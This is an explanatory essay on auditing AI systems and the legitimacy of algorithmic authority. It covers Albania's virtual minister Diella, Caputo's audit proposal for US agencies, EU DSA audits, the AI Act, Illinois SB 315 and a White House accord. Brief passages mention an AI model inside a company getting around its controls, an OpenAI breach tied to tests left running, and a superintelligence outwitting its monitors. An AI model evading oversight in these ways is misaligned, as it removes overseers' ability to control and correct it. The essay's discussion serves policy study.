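The exception for legal privilege could be just as wide. In the Workday case, a court let the company keep its bias tests secret because its lawyers had directed them. An AI company could have its lawyers direct its most sensitive safety tests too. OpenAI's technical report lists the security firm CrowdStrike among the experts hired to help the company's lawyers after the breach. Companies that may face lawsuits have ordinary reasons to hire experts this way, but it also gives them an argument for keeping the results private.

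Some details of a breach are dangerous to publish, so Chiodo goes too far in saying that a company that reserves the right to redact in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". A full account could tell other attackers how to repeat the breach before the affected companies have fixed their systems, and it could expose bystanders. OpenAI's report refers to one affected company only as "Organization 1", and the outside researchers also left out the names of some third-party services.

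Edwards's objection is harder to answer. She expects redaction to be a political and commercial decision, whatever technical reasons a company gives. The sensible response is to let someone other than the company decide. The Financial Express piece suggests that an independent reviewer with security expertise could choose what to withhold from the public version. That version would still record the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for each redaction and any serious disagreement. The company could correct errors and point out dangers, but the reviewer would make the final decision. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar approach to credit agencies that claim secrecy.

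The statement at the top of the August report already did part of this by explaining how much the redactions mattered, but OpenAI still decided what to redact. An independent reviewer would need legal authority or a binding contract to overrule a company. Otherwise, the company could reject the reviewer's decision and end the evaluators' access.

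## An AI minister in Albania, and whether an audit can make machine authority legitimate

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as minister for public procurement, the process by which the state buys everything from medicines to motorways. Diella appears on screen as a woman in traditional dress. The appointment had little legal effect, but it raises the question of whether anything, including a good audit, can entitle a machine to decide who gets what.

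### What Rama announced and what Diella does

Diella started in 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the government's online portal, where it helps people obtain official documents. According to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, Rama said Diella would manage and award all public tenders, but the government gave no details of how people would supervise it.

Diella was not formally appointed as a minister. President Bajram Begaj approved a cabinet of 16 on 15 September, and the German broadcaster DW reports that Diella was not on the list. Article 2 of his decree made Rama responsible for the "establishment and functioning of the virtual minister". Under Article 100 of the constitution, as DW describes it, only a natural person can belong to the Council of Ministers. When journalists asked Begaj whether the arrangement was constitutional, he did not call Diella's role a ministerial post, according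 to Courthouse News. Parliament can therefore question Rama, but not Diella, about Diella's work. The opposition appealed to the Constitutional Court over who would be accountable for the system's decisions (Arab News' *Experts question Albania's AI-generated minister*).

The government's next big announcement came on 17 November 2026, when Rama presented a new model of centralised procurement (Kokonozi 2026, *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*). The official account, the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, promises that decision-making "will remain human". Rama said work on the new electronic procurement system was about to start. Diella would help with technical specifications, budget limits and the evaluation of bids. It would also keep a virtual file on each business, drawn from more than 40 public registers, so that bidders would no longer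 have to collect certificates. 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* covers a video message released for the occasion, in which the government claimed more than 3 million interactions and 160,000 documents for Diella, all on e-Albania.

| | September 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who awards tenders | Diella | People, with AI support |
| What Diella does already | Helps users of e-Albania | Helps users of e-Albania |
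| How outsiders can check a tender | No details | By hand, if they have concerns |

Nothing in the government's own account suggests that Diella has awarded a contract. In a commentary on the appointment, TRT World called Diella a "supervised workflow tool", and that description still seems about right.

The last row of the table comes from a concession Rama made in the November speech. He announced a second assistant, Gjoni, for particular procurement processes, and said that, contrary to the original idea, the process would not be closed off on Diella's screen but would be "manually auditable", according to Albeu's *After "Diella," "Gjoni" is created*. The concession is sensible, but its value depends on which records a losing bidder can see and who rules on the bidder's complaint.

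### Rigging a tender without touching the software

Suppose a town wants a new school roof. The specification requires every bidder to have completed a roofing contract worth at least €2 million in the past three years. Three firms bid €1.5 million, €1.6 million and €1.9 million, and only the most expensive firm meets the requirement. A system that applied the specification correctly would reject the two cheaper bids, and the town would pay €400,000 more than the lowest offer. If an official wrote the requirement to help that firm, the system would have carried out the fraud even though it applied the specification correctly.

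Albanian prosecutors suspect that officials rigged tenders at AKSHI, the state's information technology agency. AKSHI also created Diella, according to the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, as cited in 24 Orë's *"Diella", ministrja virtuale kundër korrupsionit, u krijua nga një agjenci nën hetim*. The prosecutors accuse the agency's former director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy of violating equal treatment in tenders and taking part in a structured criminal group. They suspect the two of using unlawful criteria to favour certain companies. They also accuse two other men of intimidating competitors into withdrawing their appeals. The prosecutors have seized assets worth €40 million from five of the accused, according to Albeu's *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears at SPAK over tender case*.

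These accusations are unproven, and none of those reported concerns Diella itself. Rama has defended the agency, crediting its digital services with ending the queues at public offices (Startmag's *Why Diella the virtual minister of Albania*). But even an incorruptible evaluator would not stop the alleged scheme, because it works through the criteria and the appeals. Rama's manual checks also work only if losing bidders dare to complain. A September 2025 commentary in European Western Balkans warned that the government controlled the data and that Albania had no independent watchdog to scrutinise how the AI operates.

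One dispute over Diella has already gone to court. The actress Anila Bisha, who lent the avatar her face and voice, says she agreed to their use only on e-Albania. DW reports that she is seeking €1 million in damages from the Council of Ministers, AKSHI, Rama and a private company that helped produce the avatar. Unlike a human minister, Diella cannot be sued.

### Governing by function

Diella has had a title but almost no power over tenders. Many other systems govern by function, meaning that they settle who gets a loan, a benefit or a contract although no one elected them or gave them an office. For example, low scores from the German credit agency SCHUFA led a bank to refuse nearly everyone who received one. TRT World argues that algorithms have governed this way for years under the name of "decision support", and that Albania made the practice visible.

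*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) reports that American agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in the federal inventory for 2025 and classed 445 of them, about one in eight, as "high-impact". The count doesn't show how often officials follow the systems' output.

In *From Territorial to Functional Sovereignty* (2017), the legal scholar Frank Pasquale argued that the largest private platforms have begun to regulate markets, not just participate in them. If a buyer and a seller on Amazon disagree about a parcel, Amazon usually settles the dispute under its own rules, and it can suspend the seller. A court may have jurisdiction, but hardly anyone sues over a parcel. Amazon therefore has a kind of sovereignty over a function, such as resolving disputes, without ruling any territory.

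Parliament can change a procurement system by passing a law, which gives the public more control over it than over Amazon's rules. But a firm that builds Albanian motorways has only one customer, while a seller who dislikes Amazon can at least try another marketplace.

It can be hard to tell whether a system makes decisions in practice or only advises. If officials accepted Diella's ranking in 990 of 1,000 tenders, Diella might be choosing the winners, or the officials might have reached the same result on their own. The government could find out by having officials rank the bids in a sample of tenders before they see Diella's ranking. If they disagreed with Diella in 15% of those tenders, compared with the 1% in which they reject its ranking after seeing it, the software would be deciding many contracts that officials had signed.

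### The argument against machine authority

Legitimacy makes an exercise of power rightful, and not merely effective or accepted. The argument that an opaque system can't have it runs as follows:

1. Someone entitled to grant the power must have authorised its holder.
2. The people subject to the power must be able to assess the reasons for its use.
3. They, or someone acting for them, must be able to remove the holder.
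4. An opaque system that governs by function meets none of these conditions.
5. Good results do not make up for the missing conditions.

It follows that such a system has no legitimate authority, however well it decides.

The philosopher John Danaher argued for the second and fifth premises in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). He uses "algocracy" to mean governance in which algorithms structure and constrain what people can do. He worries less about secrecy than opacity, because people may be unable to follow the reasoning even if a government publishes the code. The better the system performs, the more tempted people are to let it decide, and the less the public understands or takes part in its own government. Danaher considers several remedies, including human review and tools that improve people's own reasoning, but doubts they will be enough.

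In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024), Seth Lazar argues that people who exercise power through computational systems owe an explanation to the whole political community as well as to the person affected. The community needs to know enough to judge whether those people have a right to that power and use it for a proper purpose and by a proper procedure. In the school roof example, the town could truthfully tell a losing bidder that she was rejected because she had never completed a €2 million contract. That would fully explain the rejection to her, but the public would still not know who had added the requirement or why.

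### Unelected people hold power too

Most countries don't elect their central bankers or judges. If these officials' power is legitimate, the first premise can't require a vote for every holder of power. *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance* (Rost, 2026) explains that such delegation can work because whoever delegates the power can monitor the institution, assess its performance and take the power back. A parliament can tell a central bank to keep inflation near 2 per cent, then read the bank's published reasons for its decisions and check the inflation rate. A judge gives written reasons, and a higher court can overturn the ruling.

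The third premise also needs loosening, because losing litigants should not be able to dismiss the judge. The premise should require only that another body can correct her decisions and that there is a lawful procedure for ending her mandate.

People are also less transparent than the second premise may suggest. Caputo points out that an official who refuses a disability claim may not know what led her to refuse it, since psychologists have found that people often misreport the influences on their own judgements. The premise can therefore reasonably require reasons that somebody else can test against the evidence, but not the true cause of a decision.

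The argument still works with these changes, but its fourth premise becomes a claim about particular systems and the institutions around them. A model might pass if outsiders can test it and the law lets them overturn its results, but COMPAS would not, because its weights are secret. Rost's own concern is a future superintelligence that understands its overseers far better than they understand it. Monitoring would then fail even with full access, but that situation is very different from evaluating a tender with three prices.

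### "The prime minister is responsible"

Another reply is that authority stays with the person who delegates it. The Albanian decree is an unusually clear example, because it names one elected politician, Rama, as answerable for the machine. Voters can remove him and parliament can question him, so the first and third premises seem to hold.

This is right as a rule about blame, because it stops Rama from holding Diella responsible. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist and philosopher, told Arab News that he feared the opposite, that a government would present its machine as perfect so that nobody could go against its decisions.

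It is a weak form of control. If the future system ranked the bids in 5,000 tenders a year and picked the wrong winner in 2 per cent of them, a hundred firms would lose contracts they should have won. Rama would not know which hundred, and voters would be unlikely to bring down a government over a contract to repair a school roof. Each firm needs a body that can reopen its tender. The prime minister keeps real authority over the system only to the extent that he can find out what it does and change it.

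In his November speech, Rama defended Albanian procurement mostly by its results. He said contracts negotiated directly, without prior notice, had fallen from 31 per cent of procedures in 2012 to 2.4 per cent last year. In 2025, 23 per cent of Albanian contracts had a single bidder, against 32.3 per cent in the EU. He compared scandals to a failed operation that makes the news while 60,000 successful ones do not.

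The figures may well show progress, but by the government's account that progress came before any AI evaluated bids. They would not reveal the rigged roof contract, since three firms bid for it after a public notice. A patient whose operation failed is entitled to know what happened, whatever the success rate. The underlying mistake is to assume that someone who knows better than others has a right to command them, which Rost, citing the philosopher David Estlund, calls the "expert/boss fallacy".

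Joseph Raz's account of authority, which Rost also discusses, gives more weight to results. For Raz, an authority is legitimate if people do better at what they already have reason to do by following it than by deciding for themselves. They needn't understand its reasoning, as long as they can judge its record. On this view, a town that wants good roofs at fair prices might have reason to obey a system that reliably finds them. Philip Pettit would object that even a benevolent ruler dominates people who have no effective way to contest what he does.

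Raz's account seems to me the better guide for routine purchases, and Pettit's for decisions about someone's liberty or income.

On either account, someone independent has to check the system, because a record the government compiles about itself proves little, and a firm can't contest a decision without evidence.

### Caputo's proposal for American agencies

Nicholas Caputo, a law professor at Johns Hopkins, proposes a way to build such checks into US administrative law. Agencies need experts to regulate complicated things, but courts and Congress have long struggled to follow what those experts do. The law therefore makes agencies record and explain their decisions, and the paperwork has grown heavy. A recent revision of the limit on fine particles in the air changed one number but took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page preamble. The Supreme Court stopped deferring to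 agencies' interpretations of law in 2024, and in June 2026 it ended the protection that kept presidents from dismissing the heads of independent agencies at will. Caputo agrees with the Court that government has become hard to understand, but thinks its remedy sacrifices expertise.

His first reform is a "Model and System Dossier". An agency would have to add one to its official record whenever it adopted an AI system that it meant to rely on in making rules or deciding cases. The dossier would cover:

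- what the system does, and how much discretion its human reviewers have and actually use
- where its data come from
- how well it performs, including for different groups
- how it fails under deliberate attack and in unusual cases
- how the agency will notice if its performance drifts
- what anyone can reconstruct about an individual decision
- every change to the system
- which officials own it, review it and can authorise changes
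- what the vendor lets the agency inspect, and what it keeps secret.

A system that recommends refusing disability benefits would need a thick dossier, and one that sorts the post would need none.

The second reform deals with updates. Suppose a model recommends refusing 40 per cent of disability claims, and after retraining it recommends refusing 46 per cent. If officials follow the model and decide 100,000 claims a year, 6,000 more people lose their claims each year, although nobody has amended a rule. Caputo would treat this as a "material" change, so the agency would have to update the dossier, give notice and explain the expected effects. If the change altered the standard claimants must meet, the agency would have to follow the ordinary procedure for amending a rule.

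A change can also be material because the model relies on different factors, has a new architecture or treats some group differently. Overall accuracy can hide a change in how the model treats one group. If accuracy rises from 90 to 93 per cent for 90,000 claimants and falls from 90 to 83 per cent for the other 10,000, overall accuracy still rises to 92 per cent.

An agency could avoid crossing a threshold by making changes in small steps. With a limit of two percentage points, it could raise its refusal rate by half a point every month, from 40 to 46 per cent in a year, without ever crossing the limit. Each new version should therefore be compared with the last version the agency gave notice of, not with last month's.

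Under the third reform, "deference to audit", judges would presume that the technical side of an agency's decision was reasonable if the agency had completed the dossier, tested and monitored the system, and obtained independent verification that it met the audit standards. An agency that skipped these steps would face more sceptical review. A claimant could still win by pointing to a specific flaw, such as a bias the audit had missed, but not just by asserting that AI is untrustworthy. She could use the dossier to find such a flaw.

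Caputo wants three layers of auditors: units inside each agency, external government bodies such as the Government Accountability Office (GAO) and the inspectors general, and a central office for high-impact systems. When something goes wrong, a court could cancel the system's decisions, send them back to the agency, order a specific repair or require an outside audit. Vendors could show secret material confidentially to the court and the challenger's experts. Caputo says a system too secret for anyone to evaluate shouldn't decide people's rights.

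### How much of the argument it answers

The proposal helps most with the second premise. A dossier would give the public much of what Lazar asks for, including who chose the system, for what purpose, and how often it makes errors. It would help individuals less, because a claimant who learns that the model is right 92 per cent of the time still doesn't know whether it was right in her case. Caputo asks agencies to document what they can reconstruct about each decision, but doesn't require the reconstruction to be reliable.

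On authorisation, the trigger would stop an agency from effectively changing the law by installing an update. The dossier would also name the officials in charge, and Caputo would make agencies disclose value choices such as which error rates they tolerate. But Congress still has to decide whether a machine should do the job at all. An audit can't substitute for that decision, just as Deloitte's approval didn't settle whether Amsterdam should score every welfare applicant.

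A presumption in favour of audited systems is only as sound as the auditor and the standard. Caputo suggests that the central office could be in the White House budget office, which has also told agencies to adopt AI faster. GAO would be a safer choice for the outside check because it works for Congress, though it can only make recommendations, like the Dutch auditors who examined nine government algorithms. Someone must also set a passing mark, or agencies could comply as New York employers do, by measuring a disparity without correcting it.

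Caputo acknowledges that his scheme could fail by becoming another layer of paperwork. It works only if the cost of an audit grows more slowly than the system's complexity. He expects this because one audit can cover many decisions, but he accepts that experience could prove him wrong. He also hopes that researchers will eventually be able to read a model's aims and reasoning directly, so courts could check substance as well as procedure, but he treats this as speculative.

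The third premise is the hardest to satisfy. Caputo concedes that cancelling every decision of a faulty system could leave millions of people in limbo, so a court may have to send the matter back to the agency while the system keeps running. The more work an agency gives to a model, the harder it is for a court to stop the agency using it. The problem is pressing in the United States, where the government is cutting expert staff while adopting AI. Amsterdam could drop its welfare model within months partly because its caseworkers were still there to take over the applications again. To be able to do the same, an American agency would have to keep enough trained examiners to work without the system, and a dossier could record how many it has.

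## Laws and proposals that would require outside audits

Caputo's plan for independently verified AI in American agencies is only a proposal. The EU already requires outside audits of the largest online platforms, and Illinois will require them of the biggest frontier AI developers from 2028. In September 2026, six technology companies also promised the White House that they would work with outside auditors. The EU and Illinois laws and the White House pledge all let a company choose its auditor and write much of the standard it is audited against.

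### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) governs how online platforms moderate content, show advertising and recommend posts. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 37, each must pay an independent organisation to assess its compliance at least once a year. The auditor is entitled to all relevant data, including data about algorithms, and the platform must publish the report.

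While the law was still a draft, the Counter Extremism Project's *Proposed Digital Services Act Recommendations for strengthening auditing regime* (2021) warned that auditors might give platforms good results to protect their consulting contracts. The final law partly addresses this by barring auditors from selling the platform related services in the year before or after an audit and from charging fees that depend on the result. However, the platform still picks and pays the auditor.

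The auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", according to the text of the law in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. Unless the opinion is "positive", the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable. The platform then has a month to adopt them or explain what it will do instead. The European Commission receives the results and can fine a platform up to 6 per cent of its global turnover for breaking the law, but a negative opinion carries no penalty of its own.

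### What the first audits left out

Nineteen companies published their first reports at the end of 2024. Holznagel (2025) read most of them for *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* and found them unambitious. Ernst & Young (EY) audited five of the eight social media platforms, including Facebook and YouTube. KPMG audited TikTok, Deloitte audited LinkedIn, and a smaller firm, FTI Consulting, audited X.

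EY gave no opinion on 14 of the provisions that apply to Facebook, including those on protecting children and assessing risks to society, on the grounds that the Commission was investigating Facebook and might find contrary evidence. Holznagel sees no legal basis for withholding an opinion for that reason. Article 37 lets an auditor explain why it was unable to audit something, which gives EY slightly more of an argument than he allows. But EY also reported that Facebook had cooperated fully, so it is hard to see what made the work impossible. FTI did audit X's risk assessments while the Commission was investigating them, and reported that it had seen no evidence that X had done them robustly.

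The audits also avoided deciding what the law means. For example, the DSA requires platforms to handle users' complaints in a "timely" way, which Facebook defines as within 72 hours. An auditor who adopts that definition checks whether Facebook met the 72-hour limit, but nobody independent has decided whether 72 hours is timely. EY's contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, stated that EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation, and Holznagel found no instance of EY rejecting one of Facebook's definitions.

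The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which sets the rules for these audits, may be partly to blame. It requires auditors to define their criteria using information from the platform, including the platform's own benchmarks. Holznagel thinks this can only mean that the auditor and the platform should measure things in compatible ways, because otherwise the auditor would be checking whether the platform complies with its own reading of the law.

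Auditors did little testing of their own. EY, for instance, reported that it had inspected one submission to Facebook's system for reporting illegal content and confirmed that the sender got a receipt. A more ambitious auditor could draw 1,000 such submissions at random, have lawyers decide which posts were illegal, and compare their answers with what the platform did. If the platform had got 80 wrong, its estimated error rate would be 8 per cent, with a margin of error of about 1.7 percentage points. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) discusses how auditors could combine sampling with legal analysis of content like this.

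EY checked YouTube's code and documentation to see whether the main factors in its recommendations matched those YouTube had published. Surprisingly, it declined to give any assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", because algorithms may not work as intended. That risk seems like a reason to test them. KPMG and Deloitte included similar disclaimers.

These are one reader's findings about a first attempt, and later audits may be better. FTI found more breaches at X than the other auditors found elsewhere, although Holznagel notes that X may comply less. Still, the disclaimers and skipped provisions appear in the auditors' own reports. The reports did make the platforms' private definitions public, so regulators can now challenge them. Facebook, for example, starts to suspend people who post illegal content after seven violations in a year, and then only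 for 24 hours.

### Self-assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act covers more of the systems that make decisions about individuals. It classes AI used in hiring, credit scoring, welfare and the courts as high-risk. Before selling such a system, the provider (usually the company that developed it) must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the law's requirements. For most high-risk uses the provider does this assessment itself, although a briefing by the law firm Cooley (2026) lists conformity assessments alongside independent audits as part of a trend towards outside review.

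A company that sells a credit model, for example, would document its training data, tests and risk controls, check that they meet the requirements, and sign a declaration. No outsider has to read the documents unless an authority asks for them. A provider needs an independent assessor, called a notified body, mainly for biometric systems when it hasn't fully applied official technical standards, and for AI built into products that already need an outside check, such as many medical devices. A hiring tool that needs a yearly bias audit under New York City's Local Law 144 could therefore go on sale in the EU without an outside audit.

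Public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance must assess how a high-risk system could affect people's rights before they start using it. They must describe who will be affected, how the system could harm them, how people will oversee it, and what will happen if something goes wrong. They then notify the authorities of the results, but they don't need approval. Amsterdam asked similar questions about its welfare model and went ahead over the Participation Council's objections, which this duty would not have prevented.

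The Act also gives people who suffer a significant adverse decision a right to an explanation from the organisation that made it, covering the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right applies even if the decision wasn't fully automated. It could help a borrower whose loan officer accepted an AI agent's recommendation, but only if the bank can reconstruct what the agent did.

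The duties on high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. An amendment in July delayed them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to National Law Review.

The Commission has stronger powers over general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots and agents. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. It can also fine a company or order it to restrict or withdraw a model. The Commission, not the company, chooses the experts and the questions, which would have prevented many of the weaknesses of the DSA audits. The effect of these powers will depend on how often the Commission uses them and whether it can recruit people who can examine such models.

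### Illinois

The Illinois legislature passed its audit law, SB 315, in May 2026 by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to publish information about their safety measures but do not require audits.

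The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a yearly audit of developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Each developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the Act defines as foreseeable risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A wrongly refused loan falls far below these thresholds, so the audit does little for the people in most of the earlier cases.

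The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's rules on frameworks and transparency reports, including its duty to follow its own framework. Because developers set the risk thresholds in their own frameworks, one with lax thresholds can get a better report than one with strict thresholds. Suppose two developers test whether their models could help a novice make a pathogen, and both models succeed in 30 per cent of the tests. One framework requires extra safeguards above 20 per cent and the other above 50 per cent. If neither developer adds safeguards, the auditor must report that the first broke its framework and the second followed it, although the models are equally dangerous.

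The frameworks are public, so outsiders can see which company chose the weaker threshold. The Act also requires each company to explain how it incorporates national and international standards, but it sets no minimum threshold for the auditor to apply.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, but the developer can restrict copying and note-taking. Those restrictions could be a serious obstacle if the evidence resembles OpenAI's transcripts of the Hugging Face breach, which were far too long for the outside researchers to read without software.

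Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish it, along with a summary, and send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer may first redact trade secrets, security details and some other information, but must describe and justify what it removes. Under the Act, the officials receive the redacted copy, though Cooley writes only that they receive the report. If they ask for access, the developer may still redact it. But the Act exempts any unredacted copies they hold from public records requests, so legislators seem to have expected officials to obtain one sometimes.

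A bad report doesn't automatically block a model's release. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, and private citizens can't sue under it, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The software reseller Carahsoft's page *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* puts the maximum penalty at $3 million per violation, which is 0.015% of a year's revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion.

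The Act defines reportable incidents much as California's law does, so it might not have required a report of the Hugging Face breach either. But an auditor would have had grounds to look into the breach, because the framework must cover the risk that a model used inside the company gets around its controls. The auditor could have asked whether OpenAI followed its own procedures when staff left the tests running in June. The terms of the outside investigation in August did not include that question.

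### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The heads of other large technology companies, including Microsoft, attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking, and to have an internal team check that this monitoring works. It also agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026), and to have an independent board committee receive the reports and make sure any problems are fixed.

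Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether the company's controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what the controls are intended to do. The accord doesn't require anyone to publish the auditor's report or show it to the government. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement names no common auditor or testing method.

On 3 December the White House announced that the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). An auditor who starts on 31 December could therefore work for a month without agreed minimum standards to apply.

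Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) points out that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, and it could perhaps act against a company that falsely claimed an independent audit. It would be harder for the FTC to act against a company that truthfully reported an audit by a lenient auditor.

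| | Who needs an outside audit | Standard | Who sees the report | If the auditor finds a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | The largest platforms and search engines | The law, often as the platform interprets it | The Commission and the public, with redactions for the public | The platform acts on the advice or explains why not; the Commission can fine it for a breach |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of some biometric systems and of AI in some regulated products | The law and technical standards | The notified body and the authorities | The provider can't lawfully sell the system |
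| Illinois SB 315 | The largest frontier developers | The law and the developer's own framework | State officials and the public, with redactions | The attorney general can seek penalties |
| White House accord | The six signatories | The company's own controls | A committee of the company's board | The committee sees to repairs |

### Bills and drafts

Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law or guidance document instead of its own Act if the federal requirements are at least substantially equivalent and include both incident reporting and independent audits. The accord doesn't mention incident reporting, so it probably wouldn't qualify.

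In June 2026 two members of Congress, one from each party, released a discussion draft of a federal bill, *The Great American AI Act* (2026). According to DLA Piper (2026), the bill would have the federal government license and oversee "independent verification organizations" and would require large frontier developers to hire one to audit them. This would fill a gap in the Illinois law, which sets out what an auditor must be able to do but doesn't require auditors to be licensed. Virginia has ordered a study of a similar system.

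Two California bills from 2025 were also about the auditors. The first version of SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and certified developers would have had a defence against some lawsuits. This defence would have given companies a strong reason to seek certification, but an injured person could have lost her case because a certifier had been careless. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would also take reports of their misconduct.

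### What an ISO certificate covers

Companies can already get a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023 for how an organisation manages AI. An auditor checks whether the company assigns responsibilities, assesses the risks and effects of its AI systems, and corrects problems. A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the organisations that issue these certificates, and national accreditation bodies check whether those organisations comply.

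The certificate covers management processes. A lender could assess its credit model carefully, record that it refuses one in twenty creditworthy applicants, accept that error rate and still be certified. A refused applicant would learn from the certificate that the lender had a process for considering such errors, but not whether the error rate was acceptable.

### Who would supervise the auditors

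Deborah Raji, a co-author of *Outsider Oversight*, proposed a broader system in 2021, which Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) describes. It has three parts:

- a national system for reporting harm, which would help decide what to audit first
- an independent board to certify auditors, set standards and oversee audits
- a legal right for certified auditors to get company data through a regulator, such as the FTC.

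In the example of the refused loan, the woman knows only that her file contains a stranger's missed payment. If 300 people reported similar mix-ups at the same data supplier, the board could make the supplier a priority. A certified auditor could then use the regulator's powers to find out how the supplier matches names. The supplier would have no say in choosing the auditor, so the auditor would not risk losing a contract over the findings.

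Raji also wants legal protection for outside auditors, because some companies have used anti-hacking laws and civil suits to stop them from collecting data.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes leaving audits to private auditors but supervising them more closely. The proposal is modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the United States created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The PCAOB inspects the firms that audit listed companies and can punish them for poor work. For AI, a non-profit body would have the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve the body's standards.

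They also propose four levels of assurance, so that readers know how far to trust an audit report. At the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the second, the auditor has more access to non-public information and examines the whole company. At the highest, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do an audit at either of the top two levels.

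A body like this could have prevented some of the failures in the DSA audits. It could forbid auditors to skip a provision because a regulator is investigating compliance with it, inspect their files to see whether they had tested anything, and require them to state their own criteria, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. But if a law says "timely" without giving a number of hours, someone with public authority still has to choose the number.

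Raji's system seems better suited to hiring, credit and welfare, where many people suffer the same kind of error and can report it. Regular audits make more sense for frontier developers, because outsiders may not notice a dangerous model before it causes harm.

### Cost, dependence and the supply of auditors

Audits cost proportionally more for small companies. A $1 million audit would cost a developer at the Illinois threshold 0.2 per cent of its revenue, but a start-up with revenue of $5 million would pay 20 per cent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that smaller firms could end up outside the system if audits are too expensive. Illinois avoids this by exempting them, which is reasonable for catastrophic risks because very few companies can train the large models involved. An exemption would work less well for hiring tools, because a small vendor's tool can reject a great many applicants.

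Auditors may also go easy on the companies that pay them. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies. They also want urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Funding audits through a levy on developers and having a regulator assign the auditors would remove the most direct pressure to be lenient.

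There may also be too few qualified auditors. Desai observes that technical evaluators understand how models behave and assurance professionals know how to examine controls and evidence, but neither group can automatically do the other's job. The accord's signatories have until the end of December to find auditors or teams with both sets of skills. Illinois more realistically gives developers until 2028.

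Some critics think audit standards have to come before audit requirements. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* proposes federal rules that include third-party audits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) replies that the duties in the plan form a sequence, with prerequisites the plan doesn't state. Raji concedes that the field had no settled standard for a thorough audit in 2021, but argues that people AI systems are harming now can't wait for one.

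Both have a point, and the answer depends on what the auditor has to decide. An auditor can check whether a company ran the safety tests it claims, or whether its records are complete, without a mature standard. FTI reached useful conclusions about X without one, for instance by applying readability tests to X's terms and conditions. Judging whether a model is safe enough is much harder, and if a law required that judgment now, auditors would probably give a confident answer with little evidence to support it. Starting early also carries a risk, because weak first audits can become accepted practice, as Holznagel fears will happen under the DSA.

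### Auditors who argue for audits

Many of the people who call for audits would earn money from them. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance, and her article discloses this. Grant Thornton's *Digital Services Act (DSA) Article 37 Independent Audit*, a page advertising the firm's services, presents the possible fines under the heading "The stakes". Cooley advises companies to prepare for the Illinois audits well before 2028 and offers to help. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists co-authors from METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that evaluate or certify AI systems, along with academics who have no obvious financial stake.

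Desai is still right that the accord doesn't define who counts as an auditor or what independence means, as anyone can confirm by reading its single page. Her remedies deserve more suspicion. Minimum qualifications and accreditation would keep out incompetent firms, but they could also keep out the uncertified journalists and civil rights groups that have exposed many of the worst failures. If a law reserves data access for accredited auditors, it should include a route to accreditation that such groups can afford.

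## What an auditor needs: independence, access and reliable evidence

Accreditation can show that an auditor is competent, but not that she would report a failure by the company that pays her, that she saw enough to find one, or that the records she relied on were genuine and complete. Researchers have measured some of these problems and modelled others using numbers they had to assume.

### Who pays

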